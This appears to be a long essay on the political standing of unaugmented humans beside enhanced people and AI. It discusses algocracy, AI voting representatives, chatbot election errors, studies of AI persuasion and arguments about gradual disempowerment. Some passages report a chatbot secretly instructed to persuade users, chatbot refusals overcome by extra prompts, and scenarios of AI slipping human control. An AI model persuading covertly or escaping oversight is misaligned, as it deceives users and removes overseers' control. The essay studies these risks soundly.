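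Bognar calls this pathway "not entirely implausible", which seems about right. It requires much larger genetic gains than anyone can offer today, and large numbers of people who continue to refuse enhancement for generations while their neighbours' children visibly do better. Bognar expects caution to fade as the technology becomes familiar. A small, committed minority therefore seems more likely than a large underclass, though a small minority would have fewer votes to protect itself.

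He then asks what a decent government could do about the two classes, and finds surprisingly little in liberal theory. John Rawls's principles of justice require equal liberties, which the unenhanced would still have. The principles allow economic inequality if it benefits the worst off, and more productive neighbours might well make everyone richer. Rawls also requires that equally talented people have equal chances, whatever their social background. This is harder to apply when talent depends on choices about enhancement, but the government already offers enhancement to everyone and can't force people to accept it.

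Luck egalitarians hold that society should make up for disadvantages people couldn't help, but not for those they chose. To decide which is which, the philosopher Shlomi Segall asks whether society could reasonably have expected the person to avoid the disadvantage. Bognar argues that both sides should agree that a liberal society can't reasonably expect anyone to use genetic enhancement. He concludes that the disadvantage is a matter of choice and that the state has no duty to remove it.

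Segall's test seems to imply the opposite. If people can avoid the disadvantage only by using the technology, and society can't reasonably expect them to use it, then society can't reasonably expect them to avoid the disadvantage and would therefore owe them compensation.

The conclusion is even harder to accept when applied to their children. A man whose parents refused to edit his genes had no say in the decision and can't reverse it. Bognar mentions that parents would make many of these decisions, but still describes the disadvantages as self-imposed. That could be true only of adults who turned down an enhancement they could have used themselves. Also, not everyone who refuses an enhancement does so because they reject the evidence for it. A woman might accept that it works and still not want it, just as some people don't want to be taller.

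Bognar also considers relational egalitarians, who care more about whether some people dominate others than about how much each person has. They could argue that large genetic differences would eventually lead to domination, whatever the law said, and that the government should limit enhancement first. But a ban would favour people who think gene editing is wrong over people who don't, and many liberals think the state should be neutral between such views. Bognar concludes that standard liberal theories either see nothing wrong with the two classes or face a conflict between basic liberal values. He also warns that the enhanced might not end up in charge, because politicians might use the anger of the unenhanced to win power and then oppress the enhanced.

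### Equality through taking part

Dienstag grounds equality in what citizens do together rather than in their individual traits. Following Aristotle and Rousseau, he compares citizenship to friendship, which nobody can have alone or force on someone else. In his view, people are equals because they treat one another as equals while making decisions together. The danger from genetically modified people, on this view, is that they will "try to leave" the shared conversation and hold themselves apart from or above everyone else.

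Dienstag writes that equality depends on "real participation" in political decisions, but this can't be a test that each person has to pass. Dienstag also mentions people with profound brain injuries, who have rights even though some of them can't take part in politics at all. Equality can't require each citizen to understand the issues either. Very few voters today could explain how much capital a bank must hold, but they are still treated as equal citizens. If equality did require this understanding, baseline humans could lose their equality as soon as politics became too complex for them.

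It makes more sense as a duty that citizens owe one another. If the augmented members of a parliament settled every question in a few seconds through their implants, then held a public debate and invited everyone to vote on the result, baseline citizens would keep all their formal rights but have no part in the real decision. On Dienstag's view, the augmented members would be at fault for excluding them. Wikler, by contrast, takes the complicated society as given and asks what to do about the people who can't cope with it.

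A duty to keep politics understandable could do harm. If a faster process would prevent a recession or an epidemic, insisting on one that baseline humans could follow might lead to deaths, including theirs. Citizens might then reasonably accept decisions they couldn't follow in detail, as patients accept surgery, if they could still choose the aims, get an honest explanation and remove the people in charge. Their ability to do these things in practice would depend on the help available to them.

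Dienstag calls equality a political commitment that people must keep renewing, but doesn't explain how to hold the stronger side to it. Someone who loses interest in a friend can stop calling. Augmented people could likewise abandon their commitment to unaugmented citizens, unless those citizens had enough bargaining power to make them keep it.

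## Taking part in government that is too complex to follow unaided

Unaugmented citizens could keep the vote and still have little idea what they were voting on. If AI systems drafted the laws, planned the budget and chose whom to audit, a person working without AI could do some political tasks well but others hardly at all. An AI assistant could help with most of those, provided it got the facts right and served the interests of the person using it.

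### What each role demands

| Role | What the person must take in | Time available | Could an unaided baseline human do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | A few candidates, or one yes-or-no question | Months | Yes, by judging results or trusting a party |
| Juror | The evidence in one case | Days or weeks | Yes, if someone can explain the evidence |
| Official | A stream of individual cases | Minutes each, or seconds | Only if people set the pace |
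| Legislator | Hundreds of bills, some of them enormous | Often days | They could judge the aims but not check the text |
| Lobbyist | Every draft that affects a client | Hours, against rivals | Hardly at all |

A voter can notice that her pension buys less than it did four years ago without reading the pension law, and she can vote against whoever was in charge. Jurors benefit from the slow pace of a trial, because lawyers have to explain the evidence aloud. But courts generally forbid jurors to do their own research, so jurors couldn't ask an AI to check the evidence. If a fraud case rested on an AI's analysis of two million bank transfers, they would have to trust somebody's summary.

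An official who must approve 960 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, which is only enough time to sign. Unaugmented legislators already vote on laws they haven't read. In December 2022 the US Congress passed a 4,155-page spending bill within about three days of its release. At 175 words a page and 240 words a minute, reading it would take about 50 hours, so members relied on their staff and party leaders. An unaugmented lobbyist would have the hardest job, because a rival's AI could spot a harmful amendment and propose new wording before the lobbyist had finished reading it.

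Citizens have never followed most of what governments do. They rely instead on parties, experts, unions and newspapers. This works tolerably well because somebody understands each policy, and that person's opponents gain by exposing mistakes. AI could weaken both conditions. An AI might put the budget together in a way that no human understands. And if the government, the opposition and the newspapers all consulted the same two or three AI systems, they would tend to miss the same errors.

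### Danaher's argument about rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organize the information and limit how people can take part. He doesn't mean that machines seize power. Officials might adopt such systems for good reasons and still end up with a government nobody can follow.

1. Procedures that have power over people are legitimate only if those people can take part in them and understand them.
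2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. So it threatens the legitimacy of government.

Danaher thinks this conclusion can hold even if decisions improve, because legitimacy depends on fair procedures as well as good results. He illustrates the trade-off with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to wherever there is space. This is more efficient than shelving books with books, but workers can't find anything without the software. They know what it is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher thinks that knowing a system's purpose isn't enough in government. A taxpayer who knows only that an algorithm looks for likely tax evaders can't challenge the reasons it flagged her.

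Danaher expects it to be difficult to design systems that people can understand. Companies protect trade secrets, and tax agencies don't want evaders to learn the rules. Machine-learning systems form their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain. Many systems also feed into one another, so understanding one may not explain the result. Language models can now produce a fluent explanation of almost any decision, but the explanation may not describe what caused the decision.

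He doesn't conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. Algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and they may be less biased than police officers in choosing whom to search, though they can also copy their designers' biases.

The first premise seems too strong, because citizens already accept decisions they can't follow, such as a central bank's choice of interest rates. Danaher replies that this reliance on experts is a compromise we should overcome if we can. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* offers a weaker premise, that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. On this view, a baseline citizen who couldn't follow an algorithm might have no complaint if she could still get reasons, appeal and vote the government out. *Democratic self-government and the algocratic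 shortcut* points to citizens' loss of voice and of opportunities to engage in politics, which good appeal procedures wouldn't make up for.

### Whether enhancement would help

In an earlier paper, Danaher argued for enhancing citizens' ability to acquire knowledge, so that no better-informed elite could take over. In *The Threat of Algocracy* he decides that this wouldn't help citizens understand government by algorithm. Moderate enhancement might make people more equal, but it would at best bring everyone up to the level of today's ablest people, who can't follow a system that sorts billions of data points either.

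Radical enhancement might go further, perhaps by linking people's minds to the systems that govern them. Danaher considers this very speculative and doubts that people linked in this way would still be separate individuals with a claim to take part.

Danaher also considers having humans review automated decisions. Since 1995 the European Union has given people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made only by automated processing, under a rule it replaced with a similar one in 2018. Danaher objects that judges and citizens would need experts to tell them what an algorithm had done, so they would be ruled by experts instead of algorithms.

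The solution he finds most promising combines the two remedies. The law would allow only algorithms that the ablest humans could understand, and enhancement would help everyone else reach that level. The drugs now on sale fall far short of this. He admits that the necessary technology may not arrive in time, and that people would also need a good deal of education.

Even if it worked, this combination would be bad for people who refuse enhancement. As enhanced experts improved, the law would permit systems that fewer unenhanced people could follow. A limit based on what an unenhanced person can understand with help would protect them better, though governments might have to give up some accuracy to stay within it.

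### Weighting votes by knowledge

Danaher modelled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Estlund thinks a government must justify itself by reasons that the people it governs can understand and accept. He therefore rejects epistocracy, even though it should produce better decisions if political questions have better and worse answers and some people are more likely to find the better ones.

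The political philosopher Jason Brennan finds epistocracy much more attractive. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares voters to jurors who convict a man without paying attention to the evidence. The man would deserve a new trial, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under incompetent decisions. He discusses giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. He also discusses letting everyone vote, recording their backgrounds and test scores, and estimating what the same public would have chosen if well informed.

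Requiring voters to pass a test of basic facts might not hurt baseline humans much, since most people can learn which party controls the legislature. Giving extra votes for higher scores would hurt them far more. Suppose 70 of every 100 citizens are baseline and have one vote each, while the 30 augmented citizens score higher and get three each. Whenever the two groups voted on opposite sides, the augmented minority would win by 90 votes to 70.

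Estlund replies that knowing more than other people doesn't entitle anyone to rule them. He also warns that the people who pass a test may share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. Brennan answers that most people vote for what they think is good for the country, not for themselves, so well-informed voters needn't neglect everyone else. But in a mixed population, augmented voters could sincerely want the best for everyone and not realize that closing the last staffed benefits office would cut off people who refuse AI. The philosopher John Dewey made the general point that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

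Another reply is that a large group can be right more often than any of its members. If 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of choosing the better of two policies, and they judge independently, the majority will choose it more than 99.9% of the time. Real voters aren't independent, and AI could make them much less so. If all 1,001 ask the same chatbot and follow its advice, the majority will be right only as often as the chatbot is.

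Brennan's argument is also awkward for augmented people, because an AI would probably beat them on any test of political knowledge. If knowledge alone earned votes, the AI should get the most. Brennan could say that only citizens should vote, but then citizenship matters as well as knowledge, and democrats can ask why citizenship isn't enough. The test would also have to either allow AI assistants, in which case nearly everyone would pass, or ban the tool that many voters would use to decide how to vote.

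### Sending an AI instead

Someone who refuses implants could still have an AI representative, and would then be augmented only in the broad sense. For example, the representative of a woman who lives on a public dividend might read a 4,000-page budget bill in a few minutes and find a clause that limits the dividend to people with a digital identity, which she doesn't have. It could tell her what she would lose, write to her legislator and negotiate an exemption with other people's representatives. If the law allowed, it could also cast her vote.

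People already use AI to review political material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, prepared for a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum to an AI and asked which candidates best matched his views.

Danaher doubts that personal AI assistants would solve his problem. Most people couldn't build their own, and companies with large datasets would benefit more. He also worries that people would simply defer to their assistants. In the human–computer chess teams of the time, strong players sometimes did worse because they overruled the computer too often. If politics worked the same way, the best-represented citizens would be those who approved whatever their AI suggested, and they would hardly be taking part. An AI representative could reduce this problem by settling minor matters itself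 and asking the citizen to decide the few that affected her most.

### Getting the facts and the client right

A representative has to get basic facts right, and in 2026 chatbots often got them wrong. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers chatbot use before the US midterm elections, including a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards might have been inactive because researchers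 did part of the testing through its developer interface. The nonprofit said its own comparison with the web version gave similar results.

Chatbots made more mistakes on harder questions. Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 voter guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States (*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post). Of these guides, 48% didn't name the congressional district the address was in, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one, so only about two in five named the right district.

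Other tests were more encouraging. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in early 2026. But the later answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites a study that found nearly a third of answers about voting incomplete or outdated. These figures vary partly because some researchers counted only false statements, while others also counted missing information.

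Most of these mistakes don't come from a lack of intelligence. Districts and candidate lists are local, and the lists change. Schaul and Duncan traced one of ChatGPT's errors to a small website run by one man, which had put a Georgia county in the wrong district. Reliable official data should prevent many such errors. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned test of an assistant that works from verified ballot data. Voters may also make many mistakes without AI. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and a researcher pointed out that ordinary search tools were never perfectly neutral or useful either.

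A representative can't learn what its client wants from official data. Suppose 60% of citizens oppose a bill, and representatives misread a fifth of all clients. If they misread supporters and opponents equally often, they report 56% opposition and the bill still fails. But if all the clients they misread are opponents, they report 40% opposition and the bill passes. Baseline humans could easily face one-sided errors like this if developers trained and tested representatives mainly on augmented clients. Clients would need a simple record of how their representatives had voted, and time to correct mistakes before a vote became final.

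### Whom the representative serves

A good AI representative could argue its client's case better than almost any person, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional canvassers.

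AI's advantage came largely from writing longer replies faster. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests a way to keep some debates open to unaided humans. Courts already limit the length of written arguments, and parliaments limit speaking time. Similar limits on AI in public hearings would remove much of its advantage, though it could still prepare better arguments beforehand.

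The same skill makes citizens easier to mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of factual claims, true or false, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A company could also try to influence its users without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the secret persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish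 from chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

The secret version failed largely because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so. Even people who saw its arguments changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it.

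This is reassuring about general-purpose chatbots, but much less so about AI representatives. A representative would regularly discuss politics with its client, which would give it many chances to influence her views. If it can also vote or negotiate for her, it can favour its maker without changing her mind. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. Auditors could test representatives similarly, by inventing clients with known views and checking how the AI voted for them.

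Chatbot makers also decide which users get help. Bot Mutiny describes an NPR test in which five chatbots at first refused to recommend candidates. After a few more prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four listed candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter, but none did so for an independent. A rule against political advice may be sensible, but it would leave an unaugmented voter without help on the decisions that are hardest to make alone.

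Rich clients would have better representatives, or more of them. A company could have its agents try 10,000 wordings of a tax amendment and propose the one that saved it the most money without attracting attention, while an ordinary citizen's representative might see only the final text. Citizens could pool their money, as union members do. If 100,000 people each paid $10 a year, they could spend $1 million a year on shared analysis of bills that affected them. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the best systems, the companies supplying those systems could choose which positions they argued for.

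### Assemblies and plain explanations

AI can also help people deliberate with one another instead of sending representatives. In a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind, small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions while an AI drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. In early 2025, the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used an online platform and AI summaries to consult residents about its future. Nearly 8,000 people took part, submitting about 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes on them. The AI made the consultation easier to follow, since nobody could have read all of that in an evening, but the city was free to ignore the residents' advice.

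Citizens' assemblies reduce the amount each person has to learn, because members study one subject instead of trying to keep up with a whole legislature in their spare time, which nobody can do. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne proposes having randomly chosen citizens oversee AI, using AI assistants to translate expert evidence and find counterarguments. He cites France's climate convention, in which 150 people met over seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. An unaugmented person can learn a lot about one subject in that time.

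Vergne overstates the case in two ways. He says assemblies can match the speed of technological change, but the French meetings ran from October 2019 to June 2020, a long time in AI. He also says that more than 60% of the proposals are now policy, but in 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. In a mixed population, augmented members might dominate the discussion. Organizers could reserve seats for unaugmented humans, give everyone the same AI assistance and let the slowest members set the pace.

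People outside the assembly would still need the government to explain itself. The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly for the public, but it exempts regulations, and nobody can sue an agency for breaking it. European law is stronger on individual decisions. In one case, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to a concise and understandable explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone wouldn't be enough.

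An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false, so people need a way to test it. If an agency tells a man that it refused his housing benefit because his income was $200 too high, he or an adviser should be able to submit the same application with $200 less income and see whether the system approves it. He doesn't need to understand the algorithm to do this. Budgets and laws are harder to check, because they affect everyone at once and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different tax rate. A government could publish a plain forecast of who would gain and who would lose, then report a few years later how accurate the forecast was.

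## Political leverage when the state no longer needs people's work

With an AI's help, unaugmented people might understand exactly what their government was doing and still be unable to stop it. They would need leverage, such as work or taxes they could withhold, and AI that does people's jobs could take most of that away. How much else they would lose depends on why governments treat people well.

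### The leverage argument

One answer is that governments treat people well because they have to. The argument for pessimism then has three steps.

1. Rulers share power and wealth with ordinary people when they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, or fear that they will revolt.
2. AI removes the need and makes revolts easier to prevent.
3. So ordinary people's rights and public payments lose their main support.

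The usual evidence for the first step is the history of the vote. In nineteenth-century Europe, rich elites gave the vote to poorer people who would probably use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites feared revolution. In 1831, after two decades of riots, Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Parliament extended the vote again in 1867, the year after riots in Hyde Park. Sweden's conservatives conceded a wider vote in 1918, amid mass protests at home and revolutions in Russia and Germany.

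A frightened elite could have offered the poor money instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use a mathematical model to explain why money might not be enough. Suppose a poor man earns $100 a week, and a revolution would leave him with $120. The rich could afford to pay him an extra $50 a week, but workers are organized enough to revolt in only one year out of ten, and everyone knows the rich will stop paying once the danger has passed. He can expect an average of only $105 a week, so he would rather revolt. If the poor get the vote, they can tax the rich every year, and he receives $150 a week. The rich therefore extend the vote, because they would lose everything in a revolution.

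If workers could revolt in half of all years, the payments alone would bring a worker's average to $125, and the rich could keep power by paying whenever they were in danger. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

If AI police made revolution hopeless, the rich would have no need to offer the poor either the vote or money. But Acemoglu and Robinson's model doesn't predict that people who already have the vote will lose it, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites can't take it back. They reason that excluding people is hard once political parties have formed. France, however, gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, a later paper,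 Acemoglu and Robinson allow for coups by elites who want to escape high taxes, and find that very unequal democracies are the most at risk. AI could therefore endanger democracy by concentrating wealth, even before it made revolution hopeless.

Fear of revolution doesn't explain every extension of the vote. British women won equal voting rights in 1928, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this mostly to changing social attitudes, though suffragettes had bombed railway stations. They add that women's votes made little difference to redistribution from rich to poor, so elites had less reason to resist. Unaugmented people who lived on public payments couldn't count on the same tolerance, because their votes would directly affect other people's taxes.

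### Three versions of the argument

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, without anyone planning it. As companies replace workers, households have less to spend, and firms give less weight to what they want. AI also produces more of the stories and ideas that people live by. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. The government also comes to rely on AI for revenue, policing and drafting laws.

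Kulveit and colleagues argue that a remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and use the money to support people who lost their jobs. Those people would then depend on the government for income, while the government would no longer need their taxes.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how a democracy might restrict its citizens. Most people are now too busy to spend all day blocking roads. If 30% or 40% of them had no job, and had AI to help them organize, he thinks a state that allowed as much protest as it does today would collapse. Whichever party was in power would feel forced to crack down. People living on a fixed amount of public money would also have a reason to silence one another, because more for one group would mean less for the rest.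 Duvenaud acknowledges that they might instead campaign together for a larger total.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments pay for schools, roads and fair courts largely because productive citizens pay more tax. A government with enough oil revenue can neglect them, and Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect, which they call the intelligence curse. They think AI would be worse than oil, because oil eventually runs out and a government still needs people to pump and guard it.

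This version is the easiest to check as events unfold. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia's about 75%. If taxes on AI companies supplied as large a share in other countries as oil does in these two, their governments would need other taxpayers much less.

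Carvalho (2025) explores a worst case in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He supposes that the US government, anxious to stay ahead of China, exempts AI companies from ordinary regulations, helps fund them and protects their secrets, until they and the security services are hard to tell apart. The companies could then punish another business, or a whole country, by cutting off its access to AI.

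Carvalho thinks democracy would be in danger even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it, because the rich would no longer need anyone else. A family that owns a car factory today hires workers, sells cars and buys food, and the government collects tax at each stage. If the family used the factory to build robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no wages or sales to tax. Carvalho suggests that such families might withdraw from the rest of society and lose any sympathy for it.

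He also expects people to become less capable. When Google DeepMind's programming system went from matching the median entrant in coding competitions to beating 85% of entrants, students had less reason to learn to code. If fewer of them learn, the same system will beat a larger share of the next generation without having improved. People who refuse AI might keep skills that others lose, but those skills would give them leverage only if someone still needed them, and AI may already be better at them.

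The three versions differ mainly in who ends up with power, and therefore in the remedies they call for. Drago and Laine, like Carvalho, think a small number of people would keep it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even presidents and company owners could lose it. Carvalho wants competition law to stop AI companies from accumulating too much control, but a hundred small AI companies would have no more need for human workers than one big one. In Drago and Laine's version, a generous ruler could choose to spend money on people, but in Kulveit and colleagues' version, that ruler's country might then fall behind rivals that spent their money on more AI.

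### The comparison with oil

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. He tested three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. They can also pay for stronger security forces. Oil-based growth may bring fewer of the social changes, such as better education, that usually encourage democracy.

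The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in 2011. Comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because the oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases since the nineteenth century. They found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes Thad Dunning's similar finding that Latin American countries rich in oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

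Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and kept more of the profit. This fits the leverage argument, because oil money can make rulers less dependent on taxpayers only if the rulers receive it. Their finding also suggests that AI revenue would affect governments less if AI companies avoided tax, though the companies might then become too powerful to govern.

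By 2013, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross was making the more specific claim that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That is less worrying for countries that are already democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic generally didn't.

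Dictators with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a serious threat of revolt spend more on their people. Oman's sultan, who came to power during a rebellion in 1970, had good reason to fear his people even though he didn't need most of their work to sell oil.

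Oil money can also make people comfortable without giving them power. Kuwait gives its citizens generous benefits and employs most of those who work. It also had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. The suspension took away citizens' main way of influencing the government but left their benefits in place.

The evidence from oil is therefore some reason for optimism about established democracies, but it can't show what would happen if a government needed nobody, because every oil state still relies on people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Norway also still depends on its citizens to run most of its economy.

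### Whether people could still revolt

Rulers have always needed other people to put down a revolt, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that robot troops would presumably have followed.

AI can also help a government prevent protests from starting. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Protesters would have AI too, and cheap drones already let weak forces destroy expensive weapons. But a government could usually afford more AI than its opponents, and might be able to shut down the AI they use.

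This would not necessarily make all rulers safe. Somebody has to be able to give the machines orders, so a ruler would have to worry about the few people with access to them. Their leverage would be enormous, but it would not help an unaugmented person living on a public dividend.

### Pensioners

Pensioners are a counterexample to the first step of the argument. Most have stopped working, armies don't recruit them and they rarely riot, yet politicians are afraid to upset them. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes the whole improvement to higher public pension benefits under Social Security. He thinks the country can't afford the system in its present form, but that no politician could get away with ending it. In the 2024 US election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about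 half of those under 25.

So people who don't work can keep both their income and their influence. But pensioners have an advantage that unaugmented people may lack, because nearly everyone expects to become a pensioner. Suppose people work from 20 to 65 and die at 83, so there are four pensioners for every ten workers. Cutting pensions by $10,000 a year would save each worker $4,000 a year in tax. A 40-year-old would save $100,000 before retiring, but would then lose $180,000 in pension payments. Someone who thinks only of their own money should vote against the cut. An augmented 40-year-old who never expected to live on payments for unaugmented people would save tax if those payments were cut, and would lose nothing.

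Many augmented people would have unaugmented parents or children, and some might have to give up a failing implant. These people would have reasons to protect the payments, but those reasons would protect them less reliably than the expectation of growing old protects pensions.

Pensioners can also say they have earned their pensions. Unaugmented people who had never had a job couldn't say this, though their position wouldn't be hopeless. Disabled Americans won a major civil rights law in 1990, even though many had no work to withhold. But anyone can become disabled, so voters who supported the law were partly protecting themselves.

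Votes are also less useful when a government depends more on someone else than on its voters. After its debt crisis began in 2009, Greece cut pensions repeatedly, even though pensioners could vote, because it needed loans from foreign governments and the International Monetary Fund. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might similarly put their demands ahead of its voters'.

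One of Kulveit's co-authors brought up pensions in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique by the AI researcher Tom Davidson. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension might starve. The co-author also thinks old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the culture. That may be true of fashion or music, but it seems wrong about elections.

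Pensioners show that a group can do well without leverage of its own in a country that still needs most people's work. But pensioners may be relying on workers' leverage, which keeps the democracy going and would disappear if the country needed nobody's work.

### Whether aligned AI would protect people

Davidson thinks aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what the people it serves want, could prevent the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would invest people's money and represent their interests in politics. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn in time that they were about to lose control. They could agree to prevent it because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

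This mainly suggests that leaders would keep their power. Davidson agrees that states would have less incentive to look after citizens whose work they didn't need, and that a small group of owners, executives and officials could end up in control. He therefore largely accepts Drago and Laine's version, which is bad for unaugmented people outside that group.

Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. If it served the government as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. He compared these officials to the British king, who has almost no say in how much tax the government collects in his name or how it spends the money.

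Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and its supporters later drove out James II. Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't see what was happening and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI act freely afterward. Competition could also force them to do so, since anyone who refused might be overtaken by those who accepted.

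The commenters didn't settle whether leaders would lose control. The more basic problem for unaugmented people is that even a perfectly loyal AI can't give them anything to withhold. Even a brilliant lawyer arguing for a striking worker's pay can't make the employer need the worker. A loyal AI could still help people vote together, spot threats early and make good use of any property they had.

Davidson also suggests waiting to address much of the problem until it appears, since a gradual change would give people time to understand it and respond. That seems risky with a loss of leverage, because by the time people were sure they were losing it, they would have less power to make anyone respond.

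### Whether augmentation would restore leverage

Whether the government will still need people who augment themselves depends on how they compare with AI. Suppose machines produce 99% of a country's output in one future and 60% in another, and people produce the rest. Ignoring any knock-on damage, a strike by all workers would cut output by 1% in the first future and 40% in the second.

| Who goes on strike | Output lost if AI replaces nearly everyone | Output lost if augmented people remain useful |
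|---|---|---|
| Baseline humans | 0.3% | 2% |
| Augmented people | 0.7% | 38% |
| Both | 1% | 40% |

If AI replaces nearly all workers, including augmented ones, augmentation brings almost no leverage. Augmented people would rely on the same property, public payments and courts as baseline humans, so both groups would have good reasons to campaign together. Their alliance couldn't do much by striking, but it would include almost every voter and be much harder to suppress than a small minority. The main obstacle might be augmented people who owned a lot of AI capital, since they would have more in common with other owners.

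If augmented people remain useful, the government can satisfy them and ignore everyone else. Britain did something like this in 1832. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, that year's reform extended the vote to the middle classes, which brought the electorate to 813,000 and left the other 23 million people without a vote. They find little evidence that the middle classes wanted workers to have the vote, since the middle classes expected workers to tax them. Augmented taxpayers might feel the same way about unaugmented people who lived on public payments. British workers eventually got the vote by frightening Parliament, but frightening a government would be much harder if AI police protected it.

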